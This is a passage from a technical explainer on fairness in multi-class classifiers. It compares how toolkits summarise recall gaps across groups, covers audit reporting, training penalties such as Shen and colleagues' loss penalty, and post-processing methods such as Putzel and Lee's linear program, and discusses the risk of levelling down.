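| Software | Summary over classes | Summary over groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI, "true positive difference" | Mean | Mean or maximum over pairs | 0.018 |
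| fairlib, as Han and colleagues use it | Root mean square | Sum of distances from the average | 0.094 |
| FairMetrics | Maximum | Maximum over pairs | 0.5 |
| Fairlearn, as Lum and colleagues describe it | Left to the auditor | Highest minus lowest, or their ratio | 0.5 for the affected class |

Holistic AI's documentation page *Multi-Class Classification* describes a metric that takes either the mean or the maximum over pairs of groups, and names neither as the default. The metric first averages the gaps over the classes, so even the maximum setting gives 0.018 here. The page counts values below 0.1 as fair, so a classifier could recognise every man and no woman in two of the 28 occupations, with no gap in the other 26, and still count as fair with a score of 0.07.

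Holistic AI also offers a metric called "multiclass equality of opportunity", which compares the groups' entire confusion matrices, so it is closer to full equalized odds than to equal opportunity. It averages over all 784 entries, which dilutes a single large gap even more.

Grazioso and colleagues' FairMetrics library offers only the maximum, which they list as a limitation. Lum and colleagues reported in 2022 that Fairlearn, Microsoft's toolkit, compared the highest and lowest values across groups and gave no measure of uncertainty. With more than two classes, the auditor must decide whether to run that comparison for each class or on an average.

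None of these summary figures shows which class has the gap. An auditor who finds a maximum gap of 0.5 still has to look at the recalls for each class to learn whether the gap is for surgeons or rappers.

### What an audit should publish

Han and colleagues propose a checklist of what to report in a fairness evaluation: the number of people in each combination of class and group, the metric, whether the comparison uses recalls, gaps or ratios, and how the results are summarised over groups and over classes, with reasons for each. Readers can then see how the evaluators calculated a number, but those who prefer another summary also need the underlying results.

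Two counts per cell are enough to calculate recall: how many people in the group truly belong to the class, and how many of them the classifier places there. For 28 classes and two genders, that is 112 numbers, which fit on one page. Anyone can then calculate every recall, every summary described here and the corrections for noise. The full confusion matrices take 1,568 numbers and also let readers compare mistakes.

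Counts are more useful than percentages because they show how much evidence there is. In the first three-tier credit example, the model correctly classified 210 of 300 true subprime applicants in group a and 110 of 200 in group b. The gap is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.044, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the same recalls of 70% and 55% came from 20 applicants in each group, the standard error would be 0.15, as large as the gap.

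The counts should cover the intersections of attributes wherever the auditor has the data. Readers can add the counts for women of each race to get the total for all women, but they cannot work out the separate counts from that total. If a count is small enough to identify someone, the auditor may have to merge cells and should list which ones. If the audit uses several folds, the counts should pool the test predictions from all of them. The auditor should also disclose whether data on the people counted was used to train, select or adjust the classifier, because readers cannot tell this from the counts.

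## Training a classifier to close recall gaps

Once an audit has found recall gaps, a developer can try to reduce them by changing how the classifier learns. Most training methods make a long series of small changes to the model, but a small change usually leaves recall exactly as it was, because recall depends only on how many people the classifier finds and misses. These methods therefore need a substitute for recall that responds to each change. It matters how closely the substitute follows recall, and whether the gap closes because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse.

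### A penalty on differences in loss

Shen and colleagues use the classifier's loss as the substitute. Their classifier gives each person a probability for every class, and the cross-entropy loss for that person is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, 0.51 if it is 0.6 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone. Their method minimises

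average loss + λ × sum over all classes k and groups g of |L(k, g) − L(k)|,

where L(k, g) is the average loss among members of group g who are truly in class k, L(k) is the average among all members of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training runs through the data in batches of 2,048 examples and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate each person's loss.
2. Average the losses over the batch, over each class, and over each combination of class and group.
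3. Adjust the model slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Only training needs to know people's groups. The finished classifier works without them.

With two groups, the penalty for each class simplifies to λ × |L(k, a) − L(k, b)|, which reweights the training data. In ordinary training, each combination of class and group has a weight equal to its share of the batch. Within each class, the penalty adds λ to the weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracts λ from the weight of the other.

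A second version compares each L(k, g) with the average loss over the whole batch instead of the class average, so it pushes classes as well as groups towards the same loss. Per-class equal opportunity does not require equal loss across classes, but Shen and colleagues added this version because performance can vary greatly between classes when some are rare.

### From loss to recall

Shen and colleagues justify the penalty with a short derivation for two classes and two groups, which they say extends to more:

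1. For people truly in class 1, the average loss estimates −log of the probability that the classifier predicts class 1 for them.
2. That probability is approximately the group's recall, so the average loss is approximately −log(recall).
3. The difference between two groups' losses is then approximately the logarithm of the ratio of their recalls, which is zero exactly when the recalls are equal.

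The first two steps are weaker than they look. An average of logarithms is not the logarithm of an average, and recall is not an average probability. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, so recall is the share of members for whom the true class comes first. Take two groups and a decision between two classes:

| Group | Probability given to the true class | Average loss | Average probability | Recall |
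|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 for everyone | 0.511 | 0.60 | 100% |
| b | 0.9 for half, 0.4 for the other half | 0.511 | 0.65 | 50% |

The losses are equal because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6, so the penalty is zero even though recall differs by 50 percentage points. Conversely, if the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.6 for everyone in the other, both recalls are 100%, but the penalty is 0.41λ.

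Even if the loss were exactly −log(recall), the penalty in the third step would depend on the ratio of the recalls, not their difference. Recalls of 10% and 5% would give a loss difference of 0.69, while recalls of 90% and 60% would give only 0.41, so the method would penalize a 5-point gap more than a 30-point gap. This would not matter if training always reduced the loss difference to zero, but a developer who also cares about accuracy will usually stop earlier.

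Loss follows recall closely when the classifier is confident and mostly right. The classifier gives a misclassified person's true class a probability of at most one half, so that person's loss is at least log 2, or 0.693. The share of a group that the classifier misses is therefore at most the group's average loss divided by 0.693. If two groups both have an average loss of 0.05, the classifier misses at most about 7% of either, and the recall gap cannot exceed about 7 points. At an average loss of 0.511, the same bound allows it to miss 74%, so equal losses guarantee the least in the classes that are hardest to classify.

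### Experiments on tweets and biographies

Shen and colleagues measured recall directly, so their results do not depend on the derivation. They used two pretrained networks to turn text into numbers, DeepMoji for tweets and BERT for biographies. They kept these encoders fixed and trained only a small two-layer network on top. They note that retraining the encoders might remove more bias. Much larger language models have since appeared, so the figures are now of historical interest.

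The first task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with authors grouped by whether they wrote in African American English or Standard American English. In the training data, 40% of tweets were happy and in African American English, 40% were sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations made up 10% each. The test data contained the four combinations in equal shares. The second task was to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, using the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected.

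The table gives accuracy in percent and the root-mean-square recall gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Tweets: accuracy / gap | Occupations: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 / 40.2 | 82.2 / 16.7 |
| Adversarial | 74.5 / 30.6 | 79.7 / 16.8 |
| Reweighting | 76.2 / 14.7 | 76.2 / 8.6 |
| Constrained | 75.2 / 15.9 | did not converge |
| FairBatch | 75.8 / 15.4 | 81.8 / 10.8 |
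| Loss penalty, within classes | 75.0 / 10.8 | 81.5 / 12.8 |
| Loss penalty, across classes | 75.2 / 11.5 | 81.7 / 12.7 |

Adversarial training is meant to remove from the model's internal representation any information that a second network could use to identify the group. Reweighting gives every combination of class and group the same total weight. The constrained method requires the solution to satisfy equal opportunity. FairBatch samples each combination more or less often during training, depending on the recall gaps so far.

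On tweets, the loss penalty left the smallest gap of any method. However, that task has only two classes, so predicting occupations is a better test of the multi-class criterion. On occupations, FairBatch had a smaller gap and slightly higher accuracy than either version of the penalty. Shen and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that resampling works better than reweighting when training uses random batches, and they suggest that very uneven classes make the difference larger. Rare classes are certainly a problem for the penalty, because a batch of 2,048 biographies contains only about seven rappers, and the average losses for female and male rappers are each based on a handful of people at most.

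When Shen and colleagues kept only the eight most common occupations, the ranking of the methods changed for small training sets, where FairBatch failed to learn a usable model but the loss penalty still worked. They suspect the constrained method failed on the 28 occupations because it is brittle with many classes.

Simple reweighting left the smallest gap on occupations but lowered accuracy by 6 points. It was much better for accuracy on tweets, because giving all four combinations of sentiment and dialect equal weight makes the training data match the test data. On occupations, giving every combination of the 28 occupations and two genders equal weight reduces professors from about 30% of the training data to under 4% and raises rappers from 0.35% to the same level, while the test data stay as uneven as before.

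The comparison also depends on how Shen and colleagues chose the strength of each method. They looked for settings that reduced bias while keeping accuracy close to the best achievable, so 12.8 is the result at one setting. A larger λ gives a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy. Reweighting, as they used it, has no such setting.

The two versions of the penalty differ mainly in how they treat rare occupations. Their gaps between women and men are almost identical, but the second version, which aligns the classes, scores 75.1 on macro F1, compared with 72.1 for the first. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and counts every class equally, so aligning the classes helped the rare ones.

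### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a recall gap by serving the better-served group worse, as the lender could by raising group a's cut-off. Shen and colleagues came close to separating levelling down from improvement for the worse-served group when they split their penalty into two halves. One half only raises the weight of the group with the higher loss, and the other only lowers the weight of the group with the lower loss.

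| Version, within classes | Tweets: accuracy / gap | Occupations: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | 75.0 / 10.8 | 81.5 / 12.8 |
| Only raise the worse-served group's weight | 75.9 / 13.8 | 80.0 / 9.0 |
| Only lower the better-served group's weight | 75.3 / 14.5 | 76.7 / 19.2 |

On occupations, lowering weights alone made the gap larger than the 16.7 points of ordinary training and cut macro F1 from 76 to 53. Raising weights alone reduced the gap to 9.0 points, almost as far as simple reweighting did, with nearly 4 points more accuracy. Part of the improvement over the full penalty may come from λ, which was 0.05 for the raised weights and 0.01 for the full penalty. On tweets, lowering and raising weights each helped, and the full penalty, which does both, worked best.

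The full penalty can make levelling down lower the training objective. Shen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 on tweets, where no combination of sentiment and dialect makes up more than 40% of the data. The better-served group's weight in each class is its share of the data minus λ, so it is negative, at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for a common combination and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for a rare one. Training can then lower the objective by making predictions for that group worse, until its loss reaches the other group's. The same happens to rappers in the occupation data, where λ is 0.01. Their share of the data is well below that, so whichever gender has the lower loss gets a negative weight.

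Shen and colleagues published accuracy and gaps, but not each group's recall. For the tweets, the published figures are enough to estimate it. The test set is balanced, so accuracy is the average of the four recalls. If the same group has the higher recall for both happy and sad tweets, and by the same amount, that group's recall is the accuracy plus half the gap, and the other group's is the accuracy minus half the gap.

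| Training method | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 52% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 69% |
| Loss penalty, within classes | 80% | 70% |

Under this assumption, the loss penalty raised the worse-served group's recall by about 18 points and lowered the better-served group's by about 12. Compared with simple reweighting, it left the worse-served group's recall less than 1 point higher and the better-served group's about 3 points lower. Most of its advantage over reweighting on this dataset would then come from levelling down. Some loss was probably unavoidable, because ordinary training seems to have used dialect as a clue to sentiment. Dropping that clue helps people for whom it gave the wrong answer but hurts those for whom it happened to give the right one.

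Whether levelling down is acceptable depends on what the labels are used for. For the surgeons in *Bias in Bios*, lowering men's recall from 71% to the women's 54.5% would satisfy the criterion for this class without finding any more women. If recruiters fill a fixed number of posts from the surgeons the classifier finds, women would still benefit, because their share of that pool would rise from 11.6% to 14.6%. In medical diagnosis, where one patient's result usually doesn't affect another's, the same change would only add missed cases.

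Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in the field and that researchers do not measure or report enough to justify it. They propose minimum rates instead. For recall, this would mean requiring

P(predicted k | true k, group g) ≥ r

for every class k and group g, where r is a level that the developer has to defend. If recalls are 90% and 60% and r is 80%, lowering the 90% does nothing to meet the requirement. The drawback is that a classifier with recalls of 99% and 80% would pass, so minimum rates replace the demand for equality with a different one. A developer who wants both could set a minimum and also limit the gap.

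### Penalising only the lagging group

Hu and colleagues similarly object that penalties and constraints on gaps tend to lower the performance of well-served groups. Their method, FairMT, still aims for equality, but for each class it compares every group's recall with the highest recall of any group and penalises the square of the largest shortfall. The group with the highest recall therefore incurs no penalty. Leaving out the matching penalty for false positive rates makes the method target recall alone.

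This penalty is one-sided only if training treats the reference as a fixed number. Otherwise, with two groups, the squared shortfall equals the squared gap, and lowering the better group's recall would reduce it just as effectively as raising the other's. Even with a fixed reference, both groups share one model, so a change that helps the lagging group may harm the other. The penalty does not encourage that harm, but only the ordinary loss discourages it.

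FairMT also replaces recall, using the average probability given to the true class. In the earlier example, that average is 0.60 for group a and 0.65 for group b, so the method would try to improve group a, where the classifier already finds everyone. Hu and colleagues allow the probabilities to be rescaled with a setting called temperature, which pushes them towards 0 or 1 when it is low. At a temperature of 0.25, the averages become 0.84 and 0.58, which puts the groups in the right order. But most people's probabilities then barely respond to small changes in the model, and recall was replaced because it had the same problem.

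### Risk-averse training

Another way to avoid negative weights comes from finance. Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, treat classification errors as losses and combine them with coherent risk measures, which are formulas that satisfy a set of axioms for judging uncertain losses. For a class whose members come from two groups, with shares w_a and w_b and risks R_a and R_b, one such measure is

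w_a R_a + w_b R_b + κ w_a w_b |R_a − R_b|,

where κ is between 0 and 1.

This looks like the penalty of Shen and colleagues, but the axioms limit its strength. If group a has the higher risk, its weight is w_a(1 + κw_b) and the other group's is w_b(1 − κw_a), which cannot be negative. The monotonicity axiom guarantees this in general, because it requires that the total risk not fall if no one's loss falls. In the happy tweets, one group supplies 20% of the class and the other 80%. If the smaller group is worse served and κ is at its maximum of 1, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64. Under the loss penalty with λ at 0.5, they are 1.2 and −0.2 on the same scale. The limit also means that the worse-served group's weight cannot double, so the increase may be too small to close a large gap.

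The method in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) also penalizes differences between classes, much as the second version of the loss penalty does. Dentcheva and Tian compared it with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by as wide a margin as possible. The table combines results from both papers. The recall ratio is the lowest group's recall divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equality.

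| Task and groups | Recall ratio: standard / risk-averse | F1: standard / risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by gender (2025) | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.815 / 0.810 |
| High income, by sex (2026) | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.781 / 0.787 |
| High income, by race (2026) | 0.74 / 0.88 | 0.781 / 0.789 |
| Public health insurance, by sex (2026) | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.670 / 0.668 |
| Public health insurance, by race (2026) | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.670 / 0.669 |

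Recall became more equal in all five comparisons, and F1 hardly changed on average. The health insurance results are averages over eight states, tested with a classifier that Dentcheva and Tian trained on data from California, and they varied between states. In the comparison by race, F1 in Texas fell from 0.675 to 0.639. The method also tolerated errors in the group data. When Dentcheva and Tian deliberately recorded the wrong sex for 20% of the training examples in the income data, the recall ratio fell only from 0.953 to 0.946. An older method, which limits the correlation between group membership and the classifier's score, did about equally well in the comparisons by sex on the income data.

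Although both papers present methods for any number of classes, every task in the table has two. The drug data originally had several categories for how recently people had used a drug, which Dentcheva and Tian merged into use or no use within the past year. The results are therefore encouraging for the original criterion but do not show that the method reduces recall gaps across many classes. The method also still works with losses, so equal risks need not mean equal recalls.

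### Constraining the predictions themselves

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) avoids the substitute altogether. It measures fairness on the labels that the classifier actually assigns, and handles the resulting jumps by training many classifiers instead of adjusting one in small steps. The algorithm extends an earlier one for yes-or-no decisions and works like a game between a learner and an auditor:

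1. The auditor gives each fairness constraint a weight, which is larger the more the classifiers so far have violated it.
2. For each person, the learner combines these weights with the cost of a wrong prediction, and takes the class with the best total as that person's training label. This may differ from the true class.
3. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the adjusted labels, the auditor measures its violations, and the process repeats.

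The resulting mixture picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision, so two identical applicants may receive different labels. The paper proves that after T rounds the mixture's distance from the best possible solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the distance takes four times as many rounds. This guarantee assumes that the learner solves each round's problem almost perfectly, and it covers fairness only on the training data.

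The version closest to per-class equal opportunity constrains the whole confusion matrix. The researchers applied it to logistic regression on seven datasets with three or more classes. The table shows results before and after adding the constraints, averaged over ten test folds, in percent or percentage points. Average recall weights every class equally.

| Dataset and groups | Largest recall gap | Accuracy | Average recall |
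|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice, by religion | 21.7 / 15.4 | 60.6 / 60.5 | 56.0 / 56.1 |
| Crime rates of communities, by race | 51.9 / 39.3 | 47.4 / 44.7 | 45.2 / 42.2 |
| Drug use, by race | 35.9 / 32.4 | 68.7 / 69.2 | 61.4 / 61.9 |
| Law school admission, by gender | 10.5 / 7.8 | 66.6 / 68.8 | 65.2 / 67.5 |
| Obesity, by age | 57.3 / 36.8 | 66.8 / 64.8 | 66.5 / 64.2 |
| Parkinson's disease, by age | 35.2 / 15.6 | 47.3 / 47.9 | 40.2 / 40.7 |
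| Wine quality, by type | 15.5 / 5.8 | 45.4 / 46.4 | 25.9 / 26.6 |

The recall gap fell on all seven datasets. Average recall rose slightly on five of them but fell on the crime and obesity data, so at least one group in each of those two datasets must have lost recall in at least one class. The constraints did almost no harm on the other five datasets, which have fewer classes.

Several of the gains are less impressive than they appear. With or without the constraints, the wine model is barely better than a constant classifier, which would have about 45% accuracy and 25% average recall, so its small gap is weak evidence of fairness. Other gaps partly reflect noise. The obesity data, for example, contain 1,490 people in five classes, or about 30 per class in each fold before any division by age.

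The printed formula for the gap may also miss the worst class. It subtracts the disadvantaged group's recall from the advantaged group's in each class, takes the largest result, and then takes the absolute value. If the advantaged group is 5 points ahead in one class and 40 points behind in another, the reported gap is 5. The figures in the table are lower limits on the largest gap if they follow this formula.

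Changing the training data remains a serious alternative. DEMV, a resampling method, left larger recall gaps than the constrained method on five of the seven datasets but smaller ones on the crime and drug data. It also gave the best overall results when random forests replaced logistic regression. The constrained method did better with gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

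The same approach could enforce the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed, though none of the versions in the paper does this. A minimum recall of 80% is the same as a maximum miss rate of 20%, which fits the general form of the algorithm's constraints and needs one constraint for each class and group. The researchers also left out large language models, citing surveys and benchmarks from 2022 and 2024 as evidence that these tend to classify tabular data less well than ensembles of decision trees. Developers choosing a model today would need to check whether this still holds.

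## Adjusting the predictions of a finished classifier

A developer who cannot retrain a model, because another company owns it or training costs too much, can still change its predictions. Hardt and colleagues did this for yes-or-no decisions, and Putzel and Lee extended the method to any number of classes. The method needs only a sample of people whose group, true class and predicted class are known. Methods that also use the classifier's probabilities can do better, because the probabilities distinguish borderline cases from clear ones.

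### A linear program for new labels

For each group g, let T_g(k, l) be the probability that a person whom the classifier placed in class k gets the new label l. These probabilities are the unknowns. There are K² of them per group, so 18 for three classes and two groups. Someone truly in class j can reach the new label l from any old label, so the new conditional confusion matrix is

new M_g(j, l) = M_g(j, 1) T_g(1, l) + … + M_g(j, K) T_g(K, l),

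which is the old matrix multiplied by the matrix T_g. Equal recall for class j across groups a and b then requires

sum over k of M_a(j, k) T_a(k, j) = sum over k of M_b(j, k) T_b(k, j).

The old matrices are known, so each condition is a linear equation in the unknowns. Finding the best solution means solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly.

Putzel and Lee offer two objectives for choosing the best adjustment. The plain objective maximises the share of people who get the right label. The weighted objective divides the contribution of each combination of class and group by its share of the population, which amounts to maximising average recall.

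The matrix product is valid only if the new label is independent of the true class given the old label and the group. The method always meets this condition because it draws the new label using only the old label and the group. Putzel and Lee write that weak classifiers violate this assumption, but the formula holds for them too. The adjustment does, however, lose a lot of accuracy when the classifier is weak.

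### Equalising recall in the credit model

In the first three-tier credit example, recall for subprime was 70% in group a and 55% in group b, and recall for the other tiers was 80% in both groups. Raising group b's subprime recall means changing some of its rejections to subprime loans. An adjustment based only on the predicted label can't separate the 80 subprime applicants labelled "reject" in group b from the 2 prime and 200 true reject applicants with the same label. Relabelling 37.5% of them all would raise recall for subprime to 70%, but it would also lower recall for reject to 50%. Recall for reject in group a would have to fall to 50% as well, and overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 62%.

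The program instead leaves group b alone and lowers group a's recall for subprime to 55%. One way to do this is to turn a share s of group a's subprime labels into rejections and a share q of its rejections into subprime labels. The two conditions are

recall for subprime: 0.70(1 − s) + 0.20q = 0.55

recall for reject: 0.80(1 − q) + 0.18s = 0.80.

The solution is s = 0.23 and q = 0.05, with an overall accuracy of 72%. This is the highest accuracy possible because, once recalls are equal, overall accuracy depends only on group b's recalls and the population's mix of tiers, and every possible change to group b's labels lowers it. The weighted objective leads to the same recalls. In this example, the program's best option is to level down by swapping some of group a's labels at random.

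### The need for a lottery

The adjusted system has to draw each person's label at random, using the probabilities that the program found. A member of group a keeps the old label "subprime" with a probability of 77% and the old label "reject" with a probability of 95%. If the system always picked the most likely label, everyone would keep their old one and the 15-point gap would return, a problem Putzel and Lee warn about.

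Recall is then equal only on average. Among 300 true subprime applicants in group a, the random draws alone would make recall vary with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Two identical applicants can also get different predictions. Xian and Zhao (2024) note in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that people may see this as unfair in itself, and suggest accepting a small gap between groups to avoid randomness.

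### Classes that disappear

Putzel and Lee tested the program on 117 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 people, three classes and two or three groups. They varied the sizes of the groups and classes and how much worse the original classifier treated the smaller groups. On each dataset, they combined each of the two objectives with each of four criteria (per-class equal opportunity, full equalized odds, one-versus-rest equalized odds and demographic parity), making 936 adjustments in total.

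In 30% of the runs with the plain objective, the adjusted classifier stopped predicting at least one class. With the weighted objective, this happened in only one run out of 468 (0.2%). A class that is never predicted has a recall of zero in every group, so dropping it satisfies the equations. If the class contains 2% of people, dropping it lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, which may be less than the loss from equalising its recall while still predicting it. The weighted objective counts a rare class as much as a common one, so dropping it is rarely worthwhile. On average, the weighted objective reduced accuracy by about 10% relative to the plain one and raised average recall by a similar amount.

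To separate the effects of the different settings, Putzel and Lee fitted a regression to the changes in accuracy, measured relative to the original classifier. For three equally large groups, balanced classes, mild bias against one group and the plain objective, it predicts these losses:

| Criterion | Predicted loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-versus-rest equalized odds | 13% |
| Full equalized odds | 5% |
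| Per-class equal opportunity | 5% |

One-versus-rest equalized odds reduced accuracy the most of the three, which is puzzling. Putzel and Lee gave every group the same mix of classes, and full equalized odds then implies the one-versus-rest version, so the best classifier under the looser criterion should be at least as accurate. They do not explain the difference. With two groups, the difference was only 2 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

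Requiring full equalized odds reduced accuracy no more than requiring equal recall, even though it is stricter. This may be because levelling down often achieves both. If the better-served group's predicted labels contain enough information, the program can add noise to them until that group's whole confusion matrix matches the other's. The noise also explains why accuracy fell most when the original classifier was close to guessing for some group. The program cannot make that group's predictions more informative, so it has to make the other groups' predictions less informative.

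### Results on four real datasets

Putzel and Lee then trained random forests on four real datasets and adjusted the predictions with the weighted objective. These runs enforced full equalized odds, so they are only indirect evidence about equal recall. Putzel and Lee measured disparity as the average difference between corresponding entries of the groups' matrices. To test the method on new data, they solved the program on 80% of the records, applied the result to the other 20%, and repeated this five times.

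| Dataset | Records | Accuracy: original / adjusted, same data / adjusted, new data | Disparity: original / same data / new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam passage | 22,406 | 88% / 88% / 83% | 0.11 / 0 / 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 93% / 91% / 82% | 0.04 / 0 / 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74% / 71% / 61% | 0.07 / 0 / 0.16 |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 78% / 73% / 41% | 0.05 / 0 / 0.07 |

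Disparity fell to zero every time on the data used to solve the program, because the equations require it. On new data, it fell only for bar passage and rose for the other three, more than doubling for cannabis use. Putzel and Lee conclude that the method needs a large sample relative to the number of classes and groups, but they don't say how large.

The bar exam result, the one clear success, is less encouraging than it looks because the classifier could barely distinguish the three outcomes (passing at the first attempt, passing at the second and not passing) from the start. Its average recall was 36% before the adjustment and 33% afterwards on new data. A classifier that gives everyone the same label also has an average recall of 33%.

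The drop in accuracy on the obesity data, from 78% to 41%, is hard to explain by sample size alone, although Putzel and Lee suspect either that or uneven classes. The program used nearly 1,200 records, or about 120 for each combination of five classes and two genders. A relabelling rule that is right for about 73% of them should do only somewhat worse on other records drawn at random from the same data. Something else probably contributed, such as systematic differences between the splits. The drop is a good reason to test an adjustment on new data, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy a developer should expect to lose.

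### The best rule when class probabilities are known

The program had to level down in the credit example because it had no information about which of group b's rejections were doubtful. Most classifiers calculate a probability for each class before assigning a label, and a developer who can see these probabilities can change the doubtful cases first. Xian and Zhao, and later Zhang and colleagues, worked out the form of the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint, assuming the probabilities are exactly right.

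Their result has a simple logic for equal recall. Placing a person with features x in class k adds P(k | x) to the expected number of correct labels. It also raises group g's recall for class k in proportion to P(g, k | x) / P(g, k), where P(g, k) is the share of the population that is in group g and truly in class k. Now attach a price μ_g(k) to each recall, positive for groups whose recall has to rise and negative for those whose recall has to fall, so that the prices for each class add up to zero. The best class for the person is the one with the largest value of

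P(k | x) + sum over g of μ_g(k) × P(g, k | x) / P(g, k).

Xian and Zhao derive the rule in this form, and Zhang and colleagues' general theorem gives the same rule when applied to per-class equal opportunity. It is easier to read after defining a factor c_g(k) = 1 + μ_g(k) / P(g, k) for each group and class. If the system knows a person's group, it chooses the class with the largest

P(k | x, g) × c_g(k).

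If it does not, it chooses the class with the largest

P(k | x) × (sum over g of P(g | k, x) × c_g(k)).

The second rule takes a weighted average of the groups' factors. Each group's weight is the probability that someone with these features who is truly in class k belongs to that group. Within a class, the factors average to 1 when weighted by each group's share of that class, so raising one group's factor means lowering another's.

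Suppose a credit model gives an applicant the probabilities in the second column below, regardless of group. The factors are invented but consistent with the numbers of true applicants in the first credit example. For the last column, suppose also that people with these features are equally likely to be in either group, whatever their true tier.

| Tier | Probability | Factor: group a / group b | Product, known to be in a | Product, known to be in b | Product, group unknown |
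|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 0.30 | 1 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Subprime | 0.33 | 0.8 / 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Reject | 0.37 | 1.05 / 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Without adjustment, the model would reject this applicant. With the factors, it still rejects the applicant if they are in group a or their group is unknown, but it offers them a subprime loan if they are in group b. An applicant with a 90% chance of being in the reject tier would be rejected in every case.

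The two versions have counterparts in yes-or-no decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) shows that if the system knows each person's group, the best rule is a fixed cut-off for each group, like the lender's 620 and 580. If it does not, the best cut-off varies from person to person with their estimated chance of belonging to each group.

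### Ties between classes

The rule does not cover ties, where two classes have the same product. In the credit example, the linear program used only the old label, so many people had identical inputs. Writing its solution in terms of factors gives 5, 2.5 and 3 for the three tiers in group b and 0 for every tier in group a. All three tiers therefore tie for everyone in group a, and the number of people assigned to each has to depend on a lottery.

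Exact ties between class scores are usually rare when the features are detailed. Xian and Zhao assume there are none, and ensure this by adding a tiny random number to each class's score. They point out that the assumption can still fail for equal opportunity when the system knows people's groups and the best fair classifier has to be random. Zhang and colleagues do not need the assumption because their theorem lets the classifier choose randomly among tied classes.

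In practice, Zhang and colleagues pick class k at random with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), rather than always choosing the class with the largest score. The smaller τ is, the closer the two rules are. Smoothing the choice this way makes the factors easier to calculate but can lower accuracy by up to τ log K, where K is the number of classes. With five classes, the loss is at most about 3 percentage points for τ = 0.02 and 8 for τ = 0.05, the two values they used. But a smaller τ weakens their guarantee of fairness on new data, so τ cannot simply be set to zero.

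### What the guarantees assume

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and in practice a developer has to estimate them. Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, takes estimates of the class probabilities and of each person's chance of belonging to each group, then finds the factors by solving a linear program on a sample. The sample needs no labels at this stage because the method uses the estimates instead.

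Xian and Zhao prove that errors in the class probabilities used to judge accuracy can reduce accuracy but do not affect fairness. This result offers less protection for equal recall, because estimating recall also requires class probabilities, even when everyone's group is known. A person counts towards group g's recall for class k only if they are both in group g and truly in class k, so the method has to estimate the probability of both together. If a model underestimates how many people in group b are truly subprime, the estimated recall gap will be wrong, and so will the adjustment based on it.

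Estimates that are calibrated in a strong sense are enough for fairness, even if they are imperfect. Among people with the same set of estimates, the average estimated chance of being in each group and class must match the true frequency. If ε measures how far the estimates are from meeting this condition and α is the developer's chosen tolerance, the true gap is at most α + ε. In experiments, recalibrating the estimates often improved fairness or accuracy, though not consistently.

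Strict tolerances are risky when the estimates are poor. If ε now stands for the average error in the estimated group-and-class chances, and α for the tolerance, Xian and Zhao's bound on the loss of accuracy is proportional to ε / (α + ε). With an error of 0.02, this ratio is 1/10 at a tolerance of 0.18 and 1/2 at a tolerance of 0.02. They also construct a case, for demographic parity, in which the actual loss grows this way.

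Rare classes weaken the guarantees further. In Xian and Zhao's result for finite samples, the extra recall gap on new data is at most a constant times

1 / P(g, k) × √((K²G log K) / N),

where P(g, k) is the share of the rarest combination of group and class and N is the sample size. (A smaller term for the accepted chance of failure is left out.) For the biographies, Xian and Zhao used about 55,000 people in this step. Rappers are about 0.35% of the data, so one gender's rappers are at most half of that, and the expression comes to more than 170. Since a recall gap can never exceed 1, the result guarantees nothing here unless the constant is tiny. The bound shows which quantities matter, but a developer with 28 classes has to measure the gaps on new data.

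### Staying close to the original probabilities

*Beyond Adult and COMPAS* presents FairProjection, a method that looks for the fair classifier whose probabilities are closest to the original ones, instead of the most accurate fair classifier. It again multiplies each class probability by a factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. FairProjection suits organisations that use the probabilities themselves, for example to rank people, but Xian and Zhao object that it may not give the most accurate labels.

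The guarantee applies when labels are drawn at random according to the new probabilities. Rates may still be unequal if the system always picks the most probable class. The paper also limits the ratio of each rate to the population average instead of the difference between them, so a tolerance of 10% allows a rate to be 1 percentage point away from an average of 10%, but 9 points away from an average of 90%.

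The experiments measured gaps in both recall and the one-versus-rest false positive rate. They averaged the two gaps for each class and reported the largest average. On Brazilian exam scores divided into five classes, FairProjection reduced this measure substantially with very little loss of accuracy. However, the original classifier was only 33.6% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. According to the paper, performance is likely to decline as the number of groups, classes and constraints grows.

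### Comparisons and newer results

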